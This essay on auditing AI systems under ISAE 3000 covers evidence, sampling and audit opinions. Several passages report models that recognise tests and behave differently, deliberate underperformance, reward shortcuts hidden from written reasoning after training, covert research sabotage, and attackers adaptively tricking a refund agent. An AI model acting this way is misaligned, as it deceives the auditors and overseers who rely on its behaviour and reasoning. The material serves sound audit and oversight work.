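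Some models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which would make detection risk higher than the auditor would estimate from the sample size. Checking past refunds to real customers reduces this problem if the auditor can verify the records without relying on the agent.

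## Sufficient and appropriate evidence about an AI system

The sample sizes in the refund example assume that the auditor can trust each item. An auditor who checks 99 refunds against case summaries that the agent itself wrote may learn very little. Under ISAE 3000, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, auditors therefore judge the quantity of evidence, its relevance to the claim and its reliability.

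An auditor needs more evidence when the claim is riskier and less when the evidence is good, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly, and the program that scores it accepts half of the wrong answers. Tests scored this way will come out near 90%. The margin of error is about 6 points with 100 questions and 0.6 points with 10,000, so the bigger test only makes the auditor more certain of the wrong figure. If a specialist marked 100 answers by hand, the margin would be about 8 points, but the result would be near the correct figure of 80%.

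Evidence includes information that contradicts the claim, and the auditor must consider it. If a developer ran a test six times and published one result, the other five are evidence too. The developer's refusal to hand them over would also be evidence.

### How auditors rank evidence

ISAE 3000 has four rules of thumb about reliability. The AI examples here are invented.

- Evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. A cloud provider's bill is better evidence of when a developer trained a model than the developer's own timeline.
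- Internal evidence is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. A log that engineers cannot edit is better than one that they can.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than indirect evidence. Watching a filter block a request is better than asking an engineer whether it does.
- Documents, including electronic ones, are more reliable than oral statements. Minutes of the meeting that approved a release are better than a manager's later account of it.

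These rules have exceptions. An outside source may be ignorant or biased, and a public leaderboard that publishes whatever scores developers submit does not provide independent evidence. An engineer's admission that the team skipped a test is probably more reliable than a signed form stating that the test took place.

Auditors normally gain more assurance from different sources that agree than from any one of them. If the sources disagree, the auditor has to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict.

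The equivalent standard for financial audits is ISA 500, which is under revision. The IAASB (2026) published its proposals in August and is accepting comments until December 15. The proposals include a new definition of audit evidence for "today's digital environment" and stronger requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final text. The current definition of audit evidence is already broad. In the Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), it includes information from sources other than the accounting records. The revision will not bind auditors of AI systems who work under ISAE 3000, though accountants who do both kinds of work will probably apply its approach to both.

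### Seven procedures and their AI counterparts

ISAE 3000 and the Financial Reporting Council's UK text of ISA 500 (2020) list the same seven procedures for obtaining evidence. Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that answers tax questions. The vendor claims that version 3.1, as customers use it, correctly answered 94% of the 1,200 questions in a published tax-law test, and that the company never releases a version that scores below 90%.

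| Procedure | AI counterpart | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the engineers how they ran the test | What the staff say happened | Whether they are right and candid |
| Inspection | Read the test logs, scoring code and release approvals | What the records contain | Whether someone altered them or left out some runs |
| Observation | Watch the team carry out the release check on a new version | That the team did it properly that day | What the team does when nobody is watching |
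| Confirmation | Ask the cloud provider for its own record of the test runs | That an outsider's record matches the vendor's | Anything the outsider cannot see, such as runs on other machines |
| Recalculation | Add up the marks again | That the arithmetic is right | Whether each mark is right |
| Reperformance | Put the 1,200 questions to the live assistant and score the answers independently | What the assistant scores under those conditions | Whether the test suits the claim |
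| Analytical procedures | Compare the score with earlier versions, rival products and customer complaints | Whether the score looks plausible | The cause of any discrepancy |

Recalculation takes little effort, and it would have exposed the contradictory totals in HackerRank's published bias results. Confirmation works less well for AI systems than the other procedures do. A bank keeps its own record of a company's balance, but few outsiders have an independent record of how a model behaves. The nearest equivalent is probably a corporate customer that has kept copies of the assistant's answers.

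### A reported score and the auditor's rerun

The vendor's 94% means 1,128 correct answers out of 1,200. This figure is internal and indirect evidence for the auditor. The auditor opens an ordinary customer account, puts the same questions to the assistant and finds 1,068 correct answers, or 89%.

The auditor has to explain the gap of 60 answers rather than pick one figure. The vendor's logs show that its engineers had switched on a search tool that customers do not have, which accounts for 40 of the answers. A tax specialist rejects another 14 that the vendor's scoring program had accepted. The last 6 change from one run to the next, and the auditor would need repeated runs to know how much variation to expect.

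The claim was about the assistant "as customers use it", so the vendor overstated the score by about five points. If the vendor had disclosed the search tool in its claim, only the 14 scoring errors would count against it, and the correct figure would be 92.8%.

The rerun is more reliable than the vendor's figure but no more relevant, because it uses the same 1,200 questions. If those questions are a poor test of tax advice, even an accurate score on them is weak evidence of how well the system gives it.

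### Tests that measure something else

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after, and ecological validity, which is whether its results hold in real conditions. A tax-law test with clear, complete questions measures whether the assistant knows the rules, but its results may not hold for real customers, who leave out facts, misuse terms and ask about the wrong year.

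Tax advisers could check the first by reading the questions and listing the skills each one requires. They could check the second by marking the assistant's answers to a sample of real customers' questions. If the assistant got 76% of those right, the vendor could truthfully report the auditor's 89% as a test score, but not as the accuracy of its advice.

Safety tests can have the same fault. A test called "resistance to misuse" that contains only blunt requests for dangerous help measures only how the model handles blunt requests. An auditor can often fix this by having the vendor describe the test in its claim instead of using the flattering name.

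### Leaked questions

The tax-law test is on the internet, and developers train models on text from the internet, so the assistant may have learned the answers to these particular questions.

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the published test questions. This finds exact copies but may miss translations and paraphrases. The auditor can also have tax advisers write 200 new questions of the same kind. If the assistant scores 89% on the published questions and 78% on the new ones, leakage is a likely explanation, though the new questions may be harder. To check this, the auditor could try both sets on an older model whose training ended before the test was published. If the older model does equally well on both, the two sets are probably about equally difficult.

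Secret test questions do not stay secret for long if the auditor sends them through the vendor's servers. Even if the vendor agrees not to keep them, the auditor would be wise to use new ones for the next audit.

### The version that customers get

A vendor may test one version and release another. To check for this, the auditor can compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes that are computed from a file and change if any part of it changes. Matching fingerprints show that the model on the vendor's servers is the one the vendor tested. They do not cover the instructions, filters and tools the vendor has put around the model, so this check would have missed the search tool in the example.

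Evidence about an AI system goes out of date when the system is updated. According to ISAE 3000, assurance about a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance about a point in time. For a claim about version 3.1 in March, the auditor needs evidence on one version, but for a claim about all of 2026, the auditor needs evidence on every version the vendor released that year. The auditor may reuse evidence from an earlier engagement only after checking whether later changes have affected its relevance.

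Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They also propose new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The auditor of the tax assistant could ask it 100 questions every week and look for sudden changes. But ISAE 3000 does not require the auditor to perform procedures after the date of the report, so the vendor and auditor would have to agree on this monitoring separately.

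### Models that recognise tests

Developers' own publications treat the possibility that models recognise tests and behave differently in them as a practical concern. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) considers whether deception or related problems could have distorted its findings about a model. The relevant points it lists include scattered instances of situational awareness, contaminated test data and the model's limited capability for subtle reasoning about evaluation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

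A model's limited capability is a weak basis for an audit conclusion, because the next model may be more capable. The auditor needs evidence on the model under examination. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one way to measure how often a model recognizes a test is to count how often this reasoning mentions one.

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses 920 of them. In 200 cases its reasoning mentions that the request may be a test, and it refuses all 200. It refuses 720 of the other 800, or 90%. If it also recognised 200 of those without writing so, and refused them all, the refusal rate for the remaining 600 is about 87%. The headline figure of 92% may therefore be too high for real use, and the auditor cannot tell by how much. (The requests that look most like tests may also be the most blatant, in which case the model might have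 refused them anyway.)

An auditor can avoid some guesswork by comparing test results with records of real use, and can also write tests in the style of real conversations. Neither method helps much with very rare requests, such as requests for assistance with a weapon, because there may be few real examples to compare or copy.

### Written reasoning and management's representations

The count of recognised tests is only as reliable as the written reasoning it is based on. In October 2026, Google gave an example of how training can make that reasoning a less reliable record. It analysed a run in which the training acted directly on a model's written reasoning, and looked at how often the model mentioned the shortcuts it took, meaning ways of earning a good mark in training without doing the task properly.

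*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the training run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training no longer acted on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The run was small and no production model came out of it, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

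An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have reported that shortcuts were becoming rarer when they were becoming more common. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

Auditors already have rules for a similar kind of evidence, the signed statements from management called written representations. Under ISAE 3000, these representations are necessary but never enough on their own for any matter they cover. Even a reliable representation does not reduce the other evidence the auditor has to collect.

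It is safer to treat a model's reasoning like a representation. The reasoning does resemble the minutes of a meeting, which rank fairly high as evidence, because the model writes it during the work and not for the auditor. But training can change what the model writes without changing what it does, as happened in Google's run. A manager who signs a false statement also risks dismissal or prosecution, while a model has no comparable reason to be careful. If the tax assistant writes that it looked up the current rates, the auditor should check the log for the lookup.

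The reasoning is still useful, particularly when it is unfavourable. If a model writes that it is taking a shortcut, that is good evidence that it took one, but the absence of such a statement is weak evidence that it did not. Researchers at Anthropic who studied models' covert sabotage of AI research also treated the reasoning cautiously, comparing it with the alternatives the model had and with how the model's behaviour changed in similar runs.

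This record may become less useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) covers two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how far it can control what it writes. Better text prediction and some design changes improve the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers had already said that OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text.

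An auditor may also not know at the time how weak the record is. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but that the test for this ability did not exist when the model came out.

### Relying on a technical expert

Few accountants could rerun the tax assistant's test or judge its scoring code, and an engineer who can do both may never have run an assurance engagement. ISAE 3000 allows the auditor to use an expert from another field, on four conditions. The auditor must:

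- evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity;
- understand the expert's field well enough to set the work and judge it;
- agree on the nature, scope and objectives of the work; and
- evaluate whether the finished work is adequate for the audit.

When using an outside expert, the auditor must also ask about interests and relationships that could threaten the expert's objectivity. For an AI system, these might include shares in the vendor, a previous job there or a fee for designing the test. An expert who played a large part in producing the vendor's figures may be unsuitable whatever safeguards the auditor adds.

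Judging the expert's finished work is the hardest condition to meet for an auditor who cannot read code. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor considers whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with other evidence, whether the methods and assumptions suit the engagement, and whether the source data are complete and accurate. The auditor of the tax assistant could ask why the expert chose particular settings and whether other specialists would accept them. The auditor could also slip 20 answers known to be wrong into the set the expert marks. If the expert passes several of them, the work is inadequate, and the auditor would have to agree on more work with the expert or find another way to test the claim.

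If the vendor's own engineers produced the 94% figure, the auditor must also assess their competence and objectivity, understand what they did and decide whether their work is appropriate as evidence. How thoroughly the auditor does this depends on how much the conclusion relies on that work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations could fill gaps in expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia. The more of the audit the experts do, the more closely they need to work with the rest of the team. The signing auditor remains just as responsible for the conclusion when experts are involved, and a report that mentions an expert must not imply otherwise. An auditor who cannot obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

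## Sampling the outputs of a system that answers differently each time

An auditor with a reliable way to check one answer still has to decide how many answers to check. Brown lists this among the unsettled questions for AI systems under ISAE 3000. Financial auditors test invoices and approvals with attribute sampling, in which they mark each sampled item as a pass or a fail and use the results to estimate how common failures are in the whole set. Much of this method also works for an AI system's past outputs.

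### How many items to check

The auditor first defines the population, which is every item the claim covers. For the refund agent, this could be all 40,000 refunds from January to June 2026. The auditor then sets a tolerable rate (materiality expressed as a share of items) and a confidence level, and estimates how many errors to expect. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, an auditor who relies heavily on a control might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less, while one who also has other evidence might tolerate 10% or more. The standard mentions a 5% to 10% risk of relying on a control too much, which corresponds to 90% to 95% confidence.

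The simplest plan is the one from the refund example, in which the auditor accepts the claim only if the sample contains no failures. If a share p of all items fail, one randomly chosen item passes with probability 1 − p, and n items all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when failures are at the tolerable rate:

> (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

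For a tolerable rate of 5%, the sample size is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor checks 59 items. Lower tolerable rates require much larger samples.

| Tolerable failure rate | Items to check, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 |

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean trials. Conversely, n clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test prompts. Seven were large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but the largest, with 2,100 prompts, could not rule out a 0.1% rate.

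The size of the population hardly matters unless the population is very small. A sample of 299 refunds supports the same conclusion whether the agent paid 40,000 refunds or 40 million, which makes attribute sampling practical for systems with very large logs.

A plan that allows no failures needs the smallest sample, but it often rejects acceptable systems. If the true failure rate is 1%, well within a 5% limit, a sample of 59 will still contain at least one failure 45% of the time. An auditor who expects a few failures can instead check 93 items and allow one failure, or check 124 and allow two. The same system would then pass 76% or 87% of the time, respectively. The auditor has to choose the plan in advance. Starting with 59 items and extending the sample to 93 if one fails raises the chance of accepting a system with a 5% failure rate from the intended 5% to 7.5%.

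### Sampling by dollar and by potential harm

Attribute sampling gives a $5 refund the same chance of selection as a $500 one. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats every dollar as an item and checks the refund that each selected dollar belongs to. Suppose the refunds total $600,000 and the auditor will tolerate $18,000 in improper ones. The auditor divides $18,000 by three to get an interval of $6,000, picks a random starting point, and selects every 6,000th dollar, or 100 in all. The $500 refund is 100 times as likely to be selected as the $5 one. If every selected refund is proper, the auditor can be about 95% confident that improper refunds total less than $18,000.

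The method is poor at finding amounts that the company recorded too low, because they contain fewer dollars to select. It cannot find items missing from the records. The PCAOB tells auditors to look for those by sampling from another source that would include them, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales.

For an AI system, the auditor could weight the sample by potential harm instead of dollars. In the earlier chatbot example, 20,000 of 10 million daily conversations were about doses of medicine, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them. If the auditor gives each of these conversations a weight of 500 and every other conversation a weight of 1, the dose conversations will make up about half the sample. The auditor must reverse the weights when estimating the overall failure rate, because dose conversations are far more common in the sample than in actual use.

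An auditor can weight refunds by their recorded amounts, but a conversation's potential harm has to be judged before anyone reads it closely. If a program labels a question about poisonous mushrooms as cookery, the auditor will rarely select it, just as they would rarely select an invoice recorded at a fraction of its true value. Giving every conversation a minimum weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

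An auditor can also sample more heavily where failures are more likely. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small models on about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems. The failures clustered, and on one problem 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By testing failure-prone variants more often and then reweighting the results to correct for this, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. The gain was much smaller in some cases, and they reported no results for cases where a model failed too rarely to measure, which is where an auditor would most want help.

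### Repeated runs of one prompt

A past refund is a fixed record, and looking at it twice adds nothing. A model may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, so testers often run each prompt several times. Those runs are not independent, because some prompts are harder than others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. ρ is 0 if runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if they always give the same result. Suppose an auditor runs 200 prompts five times each and ρ is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 1,000 / 3.4 ≈ 294 independent ones.

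If all 1,000 answers pass, the 3/n shortcut would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%, but with 294 effective answers the limit is about 1%. Kaur warns that using the effective number this way is only an approximation. Running the same 200 prompts more times would help little, because even an unlimited number of runs would be equivalent to only 200 ÷ 0.6, or 333, independent answers. The auditor would do better to run 1,000 different prompts once each.

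These corrections are often large. *Who Gets Named* (2026) ran each prompt 20 times and found that its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Different prompts can also be too similar to count as independent. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test with about 45 questions for each industrial maintenance rule, had its margin of error widen from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points after correcting for this.

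In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI developers to report margins of error, which many published scores lacked at the time. Miller treated test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. On one reading test, many questions shared a passage, and correcting for this tripled the standard error.

Across nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none that gave the correlation. In Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, for example, the developer ran 328 prompts five times each and counted four prompts that produced at least one harmful answer. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the report does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

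Repeated runs are worthwhile when the claim is about what a persistent user could obtain. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took one answer per request with randomness switched off. When they took 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Both figures are correct, so the vendor has to specify how many attempts its claim covers.

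### Temperature settings

The randomness in a model's answers depends partly on a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word. Using that setting can give an auditor steadier results, but Miller advises against it unless the claim is about the model at temperature zero.

One of Miller's examples shows how the temperature setting can change a model's score. Suppose the model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly varies evenly from one-third to 100% across the questions. At normal temperature, it gets 67% right on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it is right on every question where its chance was above one-half, which is 75% of them. The score rises by eight points, but customers use the normal setting and get the same answers as before.

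Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. In the tests for *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at that setting. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), one likely cause is that a provider's servers process each request together with other users' requests, and the mix can slightly change the calculation. The auditor should therefore test at the settings customers use and record them in the working papers.

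### Graders that miss failures

The sample sizes in the table, like those for the refund agent, assume that the auditor recognises every failure. The automated graders that AI testers use to score thousands of answers often miss failures, but the auditor can measure how often a grader is wrong.

If 1% of answers are bad and a grader misses 20% of failures, it flags only 0.8% of answers, so the auditor needs 373 clean results instead of 299. If each prompt is run five times and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6, the auditor needs roughly 1,270 clean results from 254 prompts.

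The 20% is an estimate. An auditor could obtain it by giving the grader 50 answers known to be bad and finding that it missed 10. With only 50 test answers, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 34%, and the sample would then need to be about 50% larger. Having the same grader rate each answer repeatedly helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

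Graders also reject good answers, which can push a score in the other direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction:

> true accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a model that is right 30% of the time would score 48%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%. Correcting for the grader's errors recovers the true figures, but people have to mark some answers by hand to measure its sensitivity and specificity. In one example, getting a 95% range narrower than 10 points takes about 200 hand-marked answers.

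The correction works badly when the grader is poor, because the divisor approaches zero and magnifies every error, and when failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is bad and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, then out of 10,000 answers it will flag about 100 good ones and eight of the ten bad ones. A person can check all 108, so the auditor should treat the flagged answers as possible failures and use the grader's miss rate to estimate how many failures it missed.

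### Changes in traffic

A failure rate depends on what people ask as well as on the model. Suppose the refund agent breaks the policy in 1% of ordinary cases and 11% of cases where the customer sends a photo of a receipt. If photo cases make up 10% of the total, the overall rate is 2%, below the 3% limit in the earlier example. If their share rises to 30% at Christmas, the overall rate rises to 4%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

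The PCAOB recommends selection methods that can draw on the whole period under audit. For an AI system, the auditor should also sample each kind of request separately and report its failure rate, so that a reader whose customers send more photos can estimate how often the system will fail for them. The auditor should do the same for each version of the system. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace a model without changing its name. The auditor therefore needs a record of which version produced each answer.

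### Possible prompts are not a population

The corrections so far all assume that a population exists. Under AS 2315, every item in that population should have a chance of selection. An auditor can meet this requirement for invoices and for complete logs of conversations, but not for possible prompts, because nobody can list them. There is also no natural rule for how likely each prompt is. Miller's unseen set of questions is a useful assumption for calculating margins of error, but an auditor cannot inspect it.

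| Claim | Population | What a sample can support |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of the agent's refunds from January to June 2026 broke the policy | A complete list of refunds | A conclusion at a stated confidence level |
| Fewer than 1% will break it next year | Refunds that do not exist yet | A forecast, if the agent and its customers stay much the same |
| The model refuses 99% of dangerous requests | Undefined until someone specifies the requests | A conclusion about the specified requests |
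| Nobody can trick the agent into an improper refund | Every message anyone could write | A disproof, if one attempt succeeds, but never a confirmation |

A clean test cannot move a claim up this table. If 3,000 random English prompts produce no failures, the auditor can rule out a 0.1% failure rate for prompts drawn in the same way, but the result puts no limit on the failure rate in Swahili. Kaur points out that a clean test on one set of prompts gives no upper limit on the failure rate for another without some reason to think the two sets are alike. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the test prompts are unlike ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks, for which Kaur knew of no large public collection.

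Attackers make the problem worse because they do not sample at random. Suppose one message in a million tricks the refund agent. An auditor would need about three million random messages to have a 95% chance of finding such a message, but an attacker can learn from each refusal and find one much sooner. The attacker can then reuse it and post it online. The agent's failure rate could rise from almost zero to several percent overnight, even though the earlier sample correctly described the earlier traffic.

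Skilled human testers come closer to this behaviour, but in Kaur's analysis, an expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has carried out only one trial. That trial can still be valuable. If the expert would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a failed attempt is nine times as likely with the acceptable model. Kaur calculates that a fixed test might need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. The 90% is only an illustration. To measure the actual rate, the auditor would have to try the expert on models known to be unsafe, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such a figure.

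### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Sampling logged traffic also becomes impractical when the tolerable rate is as low as one in a million. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from smaller samples.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how likely each query in a small test was to produce a given bad behaviour, even if it had not yet done so. They fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extended it to estimate the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding where to test further, but too imprecise for an opinion on whether a rate is tolerable, because the true rate could be 1 in 1,000 when the estimate is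 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which, like monetary-unit sampling, oversamples some items and then corrects for it. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000. An auditor would need access to the model's inner workings to do the same. Each estimate also applies only to the prompt tested, since harmless rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

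*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an altered model. It repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure, though it too uses signals from inside the model.

An estimate of zero from these methods does not mean the same as finding no failures in a random sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate can be far too low if the altered model seldom produces one kind of failure that the original does produce. Other methods search for prompts that trigger the failure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), they often find none for the rarest failures and return zero. The 3/n shortcut does not apply in either case. An auditor could first try the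 method on a more common failure and check the estimate against plain sampling.

### Stopping when there is enough evidence

AI testers often look at results as they arrive, test more where the model seems weak and stop when they feel sure. These practices invalidate ordinary statistical calculations. For example, someone who checks for statistical significance after every answer will eventually find it, even if nothing is wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that allows this flexibility by treating the audit as a series of bets.

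Suppose a vendor claims that its tax assistant answers at least 95% of questions correctly for every sizeable group of customers. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the true figure for some group is 80%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 4, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. If the claim is true, the auditor does not gain money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore choose each question freely, stop at any point and reject the claim if the money has reached $20. For example, three wrong answers among the first nine would turn $1 into about $23, which is enough to reject the claim.

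Zhou and colleagues also tested the opposite hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a weak group. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak area needed 15 to 25 questions to show that the system had failed. They also applied the method to a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

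Related methods address narrower problems. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines an automated grader's verdict on every answer with human checks on a selection, within a fixed budget. *SLICE* (2026) describes a test for whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The tester asks for random choices and tracks the evidence as it accumulates. Models make such choices in predictable and distinctive ways. The experiment used replies from real models but simulated the switching between them.

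An auditor could use these methods to extend a sample after a bad result without the distortion in the 59-item example. They do not help if the vendor changes the model between tests, because the old and new answers come from different systems. A pass also depends heavily on the auditor's skill. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness, because they rarely looked in the right place. Even the better auditors looked only for groups that made up at least 5% of the questions, so the test did not cover a trick that works once in a million messages.

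## Audit opinions and what each would say about an AI system

After testing, a financial auditor reports the result in one of four forms. The first is an unmodified, or clean, opinion. The other three are modified opinions. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts apart from a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them, and in a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

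The choice of opinion depends on whether the auditor found a material misstatement or could not get enough evidence to rule one out, and on whether the effect of the problem is confined to part of the accounts or pervasive. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), an Irish edition of the international standard, combines these two factors as follows.

| Problem | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
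|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if the auditor judges that it is not limited to specific items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure fundamental to understanding them. CPA Ireland gives half of an account balance as a guide to "substantial", but leaves the decision entirely to the auditor. ISAE 3000 uses the same four forms of opinion for other subjects and calls them conclusions.

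### One chatbot, four reports

Suppose a vendor makes this claim about its medical-advice chatbot:

> From January 1 to June 30, 2026, in each of its ten languages, the chatbot advised emergency care in at least 98% of conversations in which a user described a symptom on our published emergency list.

The auditor plans to have clinicians read 400 randomly chosen emergency conversations in each language. A language passes if the chatbot failed to give the advice in no more than three of them. (If the true failure rate were 2%, a language would pass only about 4% of the time.)

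In the first version of the facts, every language passes.

> Opinion
>
> In our opinion, the vendor's statement about emergency advice from January 1 to June 30, 2026 is fairly stated, in all material respects.

In the second, nine languages pass and Polish fails.

> Qualified Opinion
>
> In our opinion, except for the effects of the matter described below, the vendor's statement about emergency advice from January 1 to June 30, 2026 is fairly stated, in all material respects.
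>
> Basis for Qualified Opinion
>
> In Polish, the chatbot did not advise emergency care in 36 of the 400 conversations we read (9%). The limit in the vendor's statement is 2%. Polish accounted for 3% of all emergency conversations.

In the third, a software update has damaged the chatbot in most languages.

> **Adverse Opinion.** In our opinion, because of the significance of the matter described below, the vendor's statement about emergency advice from January 1 to June 30, 2026 is not fairly stated. **Basis for Adverse Opinion.** After an update on February 3, the chatbot often suggested a doctor's appointment instead of emergency care. In eight of the ten languages, it did not advise emergency care in 7% to 12% of the conversations we read.

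In the fourth, most of the records are gone.

> Disclaimer of Opinion
>
> We do not express an opinion on the vendor's statement about its chatbot's emergency advice from January 1 to June 30, 2026. Because of the matter described below, we could not obtain enough evidence to support one.
>
> Basis for Disclaimer of Opinion
>
> The vendor's storage system deleted every conversation from before May 1. We could not establish by other means what the chatbot told users from January through April.

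If the system had deleted only the Polish conversations, the auditor would have qualified the opinion "except for the possible effects" of the gap. The auditor would include the word "possible" because they wouldn't know whether anything was wrong.

If a vendor still had the logs but refused to hand them over, the auditor would follow a different procedure. Under IAASA's standard, the auditor must ask management to lift the restriction, take a refusal to the board and look for other evidence. If the gap could still hide a pervasive misstatement, the auditor must withdraw if that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. This works tolerably well when a company has to publish its accounts with an audit report, because a missing report is conspicuous. In a voluntary AI audit, customers might never learn that an auditor had started work and left.

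### Drawing attention without modifying the opinion

Auditors can also add an emphasis-of-matter paragraph to a clean opinion, to draw attention to something the company has properly disclosed and that readers need in order to understand the rest of its disclosures. Suppose the chatbot's vendor disclosed that it switched to a new underlying model on July 8. The claim about January to June would still be true, but the auditor could emphasise the switch because a customer buying the chatbot in August would get a different system. If the vendor had left out a disclosure that the criteria required, the auditor would need to consider a modified opinion instead.

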